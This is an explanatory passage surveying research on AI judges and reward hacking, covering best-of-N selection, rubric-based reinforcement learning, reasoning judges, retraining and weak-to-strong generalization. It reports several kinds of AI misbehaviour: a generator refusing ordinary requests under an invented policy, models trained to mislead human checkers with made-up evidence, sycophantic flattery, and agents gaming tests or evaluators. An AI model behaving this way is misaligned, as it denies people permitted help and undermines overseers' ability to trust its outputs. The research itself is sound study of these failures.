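**Pessimistic selection.** Huang and colleagues traced the weakness of best-of-N to how strongly it can favour rare answers. It can make an answer up to N times as probable as it was under the generator alone, so it can also multiply the judge's average squared error by up to N. If that error is ε² on the generator's ordinary answers, the possible loss from misjudged answers grows as √(N·ε²). With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1, the whole range, at N = 10,000.

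Their alternative gives each answer a weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where the developer chooses β, and the method sets λ so that the average weight is 1. It then draws fresh answers and keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one it keeps. Suppose four equally common answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.47, and the method returns them with probabilities of 0%, 4%, 42% and 54%. The highest score wins most often, but not by much.

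However many answers the method draws, it can't make any answer more than about 1/β times as probable as before. Huang and colleagues proved that with the right β the loss is of order √(C·ε²), where C is the coverage coefficient from the previous section, and that no method can guarantee better. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.1 for best-of-N at its best N. Developers rarely know C or ε, so they have to tune β by trial. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too cautious because it holds back every unusual answer, including ones the judge has assessed correctly.

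**Soft selection**, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), also reduces the influence of a single inflated score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The judge used a physics simulator with deliberately added errors to predict the result of each possible movement.

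Over 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty judges, compared with 49.8% with a perfect judge. But some tasks went much worse. When handing over a can of soda, the robot succeeded in five of ten runs at N = 5 and one of ten at N = 75. At N = 75, the best soft settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of judge error, from 47.8% to 52.2% for another, and from 44.5% to 45.8% for the third. No setting was best for all three.

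When Khattar and colleagues filtered out every movement the judge predicted to be unsafe in the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe movements that got through still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A longer search had more chances to find an unsafe movement that the judge misclassified as safe.

An ensemble scores each answer with several judges and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each overrate 1% of wrong changes independently, all three overrate only about one in a million. If they share the same blind spot, all three overrate the same 1%, or about 10,000 changes in the company's million. Judges trained on the same comparisons or built from the same base model may well share blind spots. Gui and colleagues note that ensembles help in some cases, and cite a 2023 paper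 by Eisenstein and colleagues whose subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Yu and colleagues lower the judge's score for unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the judge's internal activations on the generator's ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those, so they use its error to measure how unusual an answer is. They subtract a multiple of that error from the judge's score and pick the answer with the highest result.

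The table gives accuracy at each method's best N and then at N = 512. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Test | Judge alone | Judge with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the fall on all three tests, even though the researchers had trained the small network only on GSM8K. But on the other two tests, picking the most ordinary answer worked better than using the judge at all. Much of the improvement there may come from relying less on a poor judge, so it is unclear how much the penalty would help a good one. The penalty could also do harm where the best answer is an unusual one, such as a code change that fixes a bug in a way the generator rarely tries.

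Developers can also stop the search earlier by capping N. Gui and colleagues split each set of labelled answers in two. On one half, they checked whether the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. If it was, they chose the N, up to 32, that worked best on that half. They then measured the effect on the other half, so that a lucky choice of N could not count as a success.

In the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations, it gained 0.85 points, since most needed no cap. A version of soft selection did almost as well. The check on top answers predicted very well where a cap would help, but the judge's ordinary accuracy in ranking answers predicted it nearly as well.

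The method needs answers of known quality, which for most work means people have to check them (a later section discusses which ones to check). A cap chosen this way is also safe only within the range the developers tested, so good results with 32 labelled answers per bug would give the company no assurance about searching a million.

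## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge?

A generator trained against a judge learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that the judge overrates. Best-of-N sampling picks an overrated answer only when one appears among the N samples, but training makes such answers more common, so more of them appear and are rewarded in the next round.

### How a small error grows

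Suppose one in 100,000 of the company's code changes uses a trick that the judge slightly overrates, and each training update raises the odds of the trick by 10%. A best-of-100 search would come across it about once in 1,000 searches. Training would soon make it the norm:

| Updates | Share of changes that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 50 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 121 | 50% |
| 150 | 94% |

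An engineer who read twenty changes after 50 updates would have about a 2% chance of seeing the trick. After 150 updates, nearly all twenty would use it.

Real training is less regular than this, but a tiny advantage can still have a large effect. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the generator writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm reinforces each one according to its

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation)

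If seven answers score 8.0 and the eighth scores 9.0, the eighth has an advantage of 2.6. If it scores only 8.1, its advantage is still 2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores cancels out the size of the lead. A judge's error of a tenth of a point can therefore affect an update as strongly as an error of a whole point.

Training can only reinforce tricks that the generator sometimes tries. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) followed 24 training runs with four judges to see which kinds of wrong answer each generator learned to exploit. Before training, the researchers estimated each kind's exposure, which is how often the generator would write wrong answers of that kind and have the judge accept them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.595 higher as a predictor of exploitation than the judge's accuracy on a fixed test, so accuracy must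 have scored below chance. In a control experiment, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One generator exploited this from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another wrote only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned the trick.

### What carries over to new questions

Training also changes answers to questions the judge never saw. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with different graders. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

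When a judge was wrong about a single answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question. A judge accepted its own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Correct knowledge barely carried over either, since even judges that had the right answers corrected only about one in 100 answers to new questions.

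The judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question did carry over to the model. One judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other questions about former states' capitals that it had answered correctly before, including one about the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked that reply, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

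To check that so few verdicts could have this effect, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the twelve verdicts. Llama refused to answer 31% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when none of the twelve answers was rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. A majority vote of five equally strict judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. The problem also did not show up in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate.

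Using the original judge leniently avoided this loss, but Llama then gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Eleven wrong rejections during training made the model lose most of a category, whereas in best-of-N they would have removed only eleven answers.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of exploitation during training. The researchers, at the training-data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions, using 12,519 questions in medicine and 19,806 in science. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria the judge marked as met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. For example, if the judge marks criteria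 weighted 5 and 2 as met but not a third weighted 3, the answer earns 0.7.

The researchers compared two judges. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both subjects. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different companies, served as the reference grader and never supplied the training reward.

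Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. Then they calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight. All three panel members reject 39 of them, and two of the three reject another ten. The exploitation rate is 39%, because it counts only the credits that all three members reject, which makes it a cautious estimate.

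| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The exploitation rate is much higher partly because it excludes criteria that the answers met all along. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

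Under the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. A similar gap appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked there at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

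Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related claim, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific point. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Training did not change those proportions much either.

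Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the generator itself. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable it found the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ln p(answer | question) − ln p(answer | question, rubric)]

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. As the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it, the gap moves towards zero. In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end or almost the end of training, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

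### When the judge is right and the answer still gets worse

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer, if the rubric leaves out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. When the panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had these effects:

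| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and 9% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. A rubric can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but not every way the answer might mislead. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

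The stronger judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science and by more than half in medicine. But the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics to test whether the missing penalties caused the remaining loss. They also trained only once in each setting, and the panel members may share some of the judges' weaknesses.

Other incomplete rewards make answers shorter. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for writing answers that its source documents supported. A sentence copied from a source is always supported, and the model learned to copy. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the share of answers that matched the expected ones fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The average answer shrank from about 74 words to 14, and 81% of answers contained no original sentences. Some of the lost accuracy may come from short answers having less room for the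 expected facts.

Penalising copying led the model to another shortcut, declining to answer, which it did 64.5% of the time. The reward still rose, to 92.0, but accuracy fell further, to 20.2%. The study's own remedy, which gives credit for sentences the model writes itself, reduced both copying and refusals.

These experiments rely on models or answer keys to detect a fall in quality. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, instead used a task where a program can calculate each step's true reward exactly. They trained models against seven flawed versions of this exact checker. A model trained against an overly generous version learned to pad its work. Its score from that checker reached 0.940, while its true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The test had only 96 episodes, so some of that fall could be chance.

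### Does reasoning make a judge harder to exploit?

Reasoning judges usually do better than others on tests of judging. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether they also train better generators. The work took place at Meta, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference grader. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train judges of two kinds:

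- Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, predicted the score directly.
- Reasoning judges, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching its scores.

The judges were used to train three small generators for up to 1,200 steps. The generators exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Most came to earn the maximum score of 9 from their judge, but their scores from the reference grader eventually fell, as in the best-of-N experiments of the previous section. With a larger judge, the reference grader's scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither a penalty on KL divergence nor rubrics written by the reference grader prevented the fall.

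With the reasoning judges, the reference grader's scores kept rising, and rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps, but these scores were misleading. When the researchers read 100 examples from one Llama generator, they found the same pattern throughout. The model declined an ordinary request, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success, then cited an invented policy that forbade it and declared that its refusal was correct.

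The reference grader gave these answers high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. GPT-4.1 also favored the model on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, preferring its creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. That score put an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. So the high scores are not evidence that reasoning judges produce better generators.

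A judge's earlier agreement with the reference grader also did not predict how highly the grader would score generators trained with that judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and the largest non-reasoning judge 87.8, yet only the reasoning judge produced generators that the reference grader scored highly. Reasoning judges trained without the reference grader's written reasoning didn't produce such generators. The successful judge may have picked up the grader's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so answers that fooled the judge also fooled the grader.

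### People as the judge

Training on human approval can produce the same problem without a judge model's errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage or each solution to a programming problem. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning to increase human approval, people judged more of its answers correct, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate of false acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

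The models learned to defend wrong answers with more coherent arguments and with selective or invented evidence, though nobody had told them to mislead. Their wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that people tried. The models are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

A milder version reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping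 sycophancy in check.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

### Exploits that people can read

Reinforcement learning stores what a generator has learned in its weights, billions of numbers in which an exploit is hard to find and remove. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved the generator's written instructions instead and left its weights unchanged. The generator answers a batch of questions under one set of instructions, and a stronger model reads the answers and rewards and proposes a revision. The method keeps the revision as a candidate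 if it raises the average reward.

They tried this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One rewarded the model for following wrong hints in multiple-choice questions, and another for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In the third, a model had to criticise its own answer, but the criticism tended to lower its score. Revised instructions that led to frequent exploitation usually described the exploit in plain language. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

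The researchers then had a model delete the lines that described the exploit. The flawed reward fell, the true reward rose, and exploitation became less common. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the generator as this method did.

The conditions were favourable, though. In most runs, the researchers asked the stronger model to look for exploits, and they told the model that edited the instructions which exploit to remove. They also chose exploits that a model can carry out without writing out any reasoning, which puts monitoring of written reasoning at a disadvantage.

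### Are newer models cheating less?

Some of the newest models rarely cheat in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same month, in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the developer seems to matter as well as the release date.

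The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) was bleaker. It found that modern agents often cheat, sometimes against explicit instructions. For example, they write programs that pass the automated tests without solving the problem.

Gray Swan's test measures how finished models behave, not the effect of training one against a judge. A low score could come from better grading during training, from training specifically against cheating, or from something else. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company had changed both its grading during reinforcement learning and its pre-training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of better grading.

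## Does the judge stay accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on?

The judge is often less accurate on such answers, and whether developers can fix this depends on how the answers differ. The company's judge learned from a few thousand ordinary code changes. A search through a million candidates favours unusual ones, and training a generator against the judge produces kinds of change that the judge has never scored. Engineers can still grade these changes and use the new grades to correct the judge. Correcting it is harder if the company uses it on changes that no engineer can grade, such as a new cryptographic protocol. The judge must then apply what it learned from easier work, and nobody can check directly whether it does so correctly.

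### How a search changes the answers

Developers usually estimate a judge's error rate from graded answers that they kept out of training. If the judge must score a different mix of answers, they can weight the graded ones to match:

error rate on new answers = average of w(y) × error(y) over the graded answers, with w(y) = p_new(y) / p_old(y)

Here error(y) is 1 if the judge is wrong about answer y and 0 if it is right, and p_old and p_new are the answer's probabilities before and after the shift. The correction works only if the graded answers include some like those the search returns. When the company keeps the top twenty changes in a million, w is 50,000 for changes in that range and 0 for all others. Even if the engineers had graded 3,000 changes from the same generator, the chance that any of them fell in that range would be only about 6%.

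The grades also affect which answers the search returns. Suppose biologists measure 100 equally good variants of a protein, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. A model that memorises the measurements has an average error of about zero across all 100 variants. But its score for the top variant is about 2.5 points too high on average, because the top variant is the one with the largest positive error.

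Clara Fannjiang and colleagues named this problem *feedback covariate shift* in a 2022 paper on protein design. The true value of each protein stays the same, but the proteins that biologists test next depend on the measurements that trained the model. Their method predicts a range of values for each new design. Over many repetitions, the ranges contain the true value at least as often as the user asks, for example 90% of the time, whatever model made the predictions. To set the range, the method calculates how likely the design process would have been to choose each measured protein if that protein had been missing from the training data. This requires knowing how likely the process is to choose any given design. The ranges can also become too wide to be useful when the designs are very different from every measured protein.

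Even without any search, a judge can be less accurate than expected if developers tuned it on very few examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated directories of code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, its scores matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

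Senior engineers had scored only the 15 directories. The other 39 scores came from a model that Wahi had tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so some of the fall may come from differences between that model and the engineers. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, such as tighter definitions and score caps for known defects, had left agreement on the full set between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score.

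### Retraining the judge as the generator changes

Ye and Benton tested the most direct remedy, which is to keep grading what the generator writes and keep updating the judge:

1. Train the generator against the judge.
2. Stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Have the expert criticise and score a sample of the generator's latest answers.
4. Update the judge with this feedback, then continue training.

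In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read AI safety research proposals and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for the expert. In both settings, the judge started as a copy of the generator.

To measure the best possible result, the researchers also trained each generator directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded answers and raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They then reported how much of this improvement each cheaper method achieved:

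performance gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer grades | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
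| Fine-tuned on more grades | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The prompting method did not change the judge's weights. Instead, a strong model compared ten of the expert's assessments with the judge's and wrote a rubric to bring the judge closer to the expert. For stories, the researchers generated 20 such rubrics, measured how well the judge agreed with the expert under each, and combined the best three. They then trained the generator, and after every 50 steps the expert gave 100 grades to check whether quality had fallen. The expert spent most of their time on these checks and on choosing among the rubrics.

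For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the judge without updates. Even for stories, nearly all the benefit came from the first update. After 350 steps of training, the researchers collected new feedback and rewrote the prompts, but the judge generally did not regain its initial agreement with the expert. Giving the judge examples of the expert's grading instead of a rubric mostly failed too, though a version with separate examples for each story prompt recovered about 35% of the gap using about 5,000 expert grades.

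Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained the judge to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the criticism, and repeated this on fresh answers every few hundred steps. For stories, the version that needed the fewest expert assessments used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 in each later round. Fine-tuning on too small a first batch made the story judge agree less with the expert than it had before.

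The written criticism mattered more than the score. A judge trained to predict only the expert's scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round, although it had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. A judge trained on only the criticism did as well as one trained on both. A score gives the judge little information about why a story is good, so the judge is more likely to learn the wrong reason.

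Ye and Benton also tested whether the prompting method works better when the expert grades selected answers instead of random ones. They tried selecting the answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and those on which the judge and expert disagreed most. Neither did better than random selection. Two prompts written from the same graded answers differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average. But Ye and Benton chose from only about 100 answers, and a prompt can hold only five to ten full assessments, so their result doesn't rule out that selection helps when thousands of grades go into fine-tuning.

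In another experiment, they retrained the original story generator with the judge from each round. The judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original generator's. After several hundred training steps, the later judges agreed with the expert more, a difference that a test on only the earlier stories would have missed. Training with the judge from round two or three recovered the full gap, but training with the first judge, which had seen only the original generator's stories, did not.

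Agreement with the expert does give some warning. For a small training step, the expected change is roughly

change in expert's score ≈ η × average of (expert's score × judge's advantage)

where η is the size of the step and the advantage, as in GRPO, compares an answer's score with the average for the same prompt. If the two graders' scores tend to rise and fall together, the expert's score should go up. In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell while this relationship was still positive, and the estimate usually predicted a rise even then. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden breakdowns, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, may explain the error. They also found it hard to undo overoptimisation once it had happened, which is a good reason to check often.

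The experiments cover two tasks, with one or two runs per method. A model is probably a more consistent expert than a group of people. Claude Opus 4.1's repeated scores for a single story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. The human researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about research proposals, so a judge might need many more human grades to learn their preferences.

Retraining also needs accurate labels. If models supply them, as in the last rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2, and both the grader and its checker miss a flaw in an answer, the next judge would be trained on a wrong label.

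### Why recorded reviews are not enough

A company could save effort by recording an expert's reviews once and training the judge on the recordings. Balcan and colleagues, whose step-by-step search appeared earlier, proved that this can leave far more false acceptances than training on cases that the judge's own decisions produce. Their proof uses an artificial generator, which might look like this:

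- It has 1,000 ambiguous steps, of which 250 are wrong, and proposes one of them about once in 80 attempts.
- Otherwise it proposes one of 80,000 routine steps, of which exactly one is wrong.
- If the judge ever rejects a correct step, the generator changes its behaviour and proposes the wrong routine step half the time.

Suppose developers record 10,000 of this generator's proposals, along with a perfect judge's verdicts on them. The recordings include, on average, at most about 125 of the 1,000 ambiguous steps, and the chance that they miss the wrong routine step is at least 7 in 8. They also never show how the generator behaves after a wrong rejection, because a perfect judge never makes one.

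A judge trained on these recordings has no good way to handle steps it hasn't seen. If it rejects most unseen routine steps, it rejects many correct ones. If it accepts most of them, it will probably accept the wrong one too. In that case, it also lets wrong steps through if it accepts unseen ambiguous steps. If it rejects those, it rejects correct steps, and the generator then keeps proposing the wrong routine step, which the judge probably accepts.

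Balcan and colleagues proved that, with n ambiguous steps and m recordings, such a judge either falsely rejects a step in at least 3 of every 64 runs or falsely accepts steps at a rate proportional to n/m. A judge trained on the results of its own decisions can reduce false acceptances to about 1/m, with false rejections at about n/m, ignoring constants and logarithms. It does better because its wrong rejections during training reveal the generator's changed behaviour, and the expert can then label the wrong routine step.

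The theorem is mainly about how quickly errors shrink with more data. For the example above, it guarantees a false-acceptance rate of only about 0.01%. Few real generators would respond to a wrong rejection in such a damaging way, but a milder version seems plausible. If the company's judge rejects a sound fix, the coding model will try something else, and its second attempt may be worse than anything in the engineers' past reviews.

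Interactive training can sometimes work without an expert to label each step. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and developers have all of them, a program can label any step by checking whether the steps up to that point match the start of one of those solutions. Developers still have to train the judge on cases that its own decisions produce.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda, notes that online training reduces the shift between training and use but still allows single errors. Such errors matter little when the judge ranks short stories, but one false acceptance could let a backdoor into the company's program.

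### From easy problems to hard ones

When people cannot grade the new answers, fresh grades are not an option, but a judge trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained generators and judges on levels 1 to 3. For levels 4 and 5, the models got only the questions.

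The judges scored the individual steps and the final answer. The researchers chose an answer by *weighted voting*, which adds up the judge's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions that end in 12 score 0.2 each and one that ends in 15 scores 0.9, weighted voting picks 15, while a plain majority vote picks 12.

When the judge helped choose among 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator solved 52.5% of the problems on a test covering all five levels. Generators of the same size trained on the easy levels solved at most 46.0% with plain majority voting over 256 solutions. The judge's advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder problems. In a programming test, using a judge trained only on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%.

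The results were weaker when the researchers used the judge to train a generator. In one set of runs, a 7-billion-parameter generator improved from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy levels but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones, or about seven more problems out of 262. A generator trained without a judge, on easy problems with known answers, reached 14.1% on the hard levels. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels, which a developer without answers to the hard problems couldn't do.

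The models in the experiment are old, and today's models solve these problems easily. The experiment still shows that a judge's skill can carry over to harder problems of the same kind. But level 5 problems have the same format as level 3 problems, use much of the same mathematics and have answers that people can check. The step from a bug fix that engineers understand to a protocol that nobody understands may be much larger.

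### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another approach is to accept some wrong labels on the hard problems and hope that a strong model learns the right rule anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

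They introduced the performance-gap measure that Ye and Benton later borrowed, but their version measures the gap from the weak supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60%, a strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same model trained on correct labels scores 90%, then training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap.

The strong models almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing to over 40%. The models did worst on the task closest to this subject, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap there, and almost never more than 20%.

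Part of the reason is that the strong models copied their supervisors' errors. A strong model that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, but the real models agreed more often than that. When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data.

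Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the strong model for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no method worked in every setting. For example, passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess but not on preferences.

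*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers a mathematical explanation for why the strong model can beat its supervisor. For predicting numbers, it proves that

strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between the two

with each quantity measured as an average squared difference. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the two models differ by 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. The reason is geometric. Suppose the strong model can represent a range of rules that includes the true one, and that any blend of two rules in the range is also in it. Training picks the rule in the range that is closest to the supervisor's labels. The supervisor, the trained model and the truth then form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the trained model, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The argument fails if the supervisor's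 mistakes are themselves within the range, because the strong model can then copy them exactly.

Later work found that the method is fragile when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested supervisors on examples unlike their training data and found that the strong models rarely recovered as much of the gap as they did without a shift. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studied labels that follow a misleading pattern because some groups are rare in the data, and found that retraining the strong model on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved results.

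*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, models trained on a weaker model's labels still performed worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage after a distribution shift. Its method learns which of the weaker model's labels to trust, and its subtitle describes the result as "near-lossless". Methods of this kind can drop bad labels that look unreliable, but it is much harder for them to drop a mistake that the weaker model makes confidently every time.

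### Approval or truth?

Suppose the engineers grade 10,000 code changes and approve 200 that contain a subtle security flaw. A judge that always recognised correct code would match 98% of their grades, while one that predicted the engineers' approval would match all of them, including the mistakes. Training rewards matching the grades, so with enough data it favours the judge that predicts approval. As Burns and colleagues point out, a strong model that perfectly fitted unlimited labels from a weak supervisor would be no better than that supervisor. They call this the "human simulator" failure, a term from earlier theoretical work, because the model learns to predict what a person would say instead of what is true.

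An ordinary test can't detect the problem, because its grades come from the same engineers. If they make mistakes at the same rate on the test set, the judge that predicts approval again scores 100% and the more truthful judge scores 98%, so the test would lead the company to choose the worse judge.

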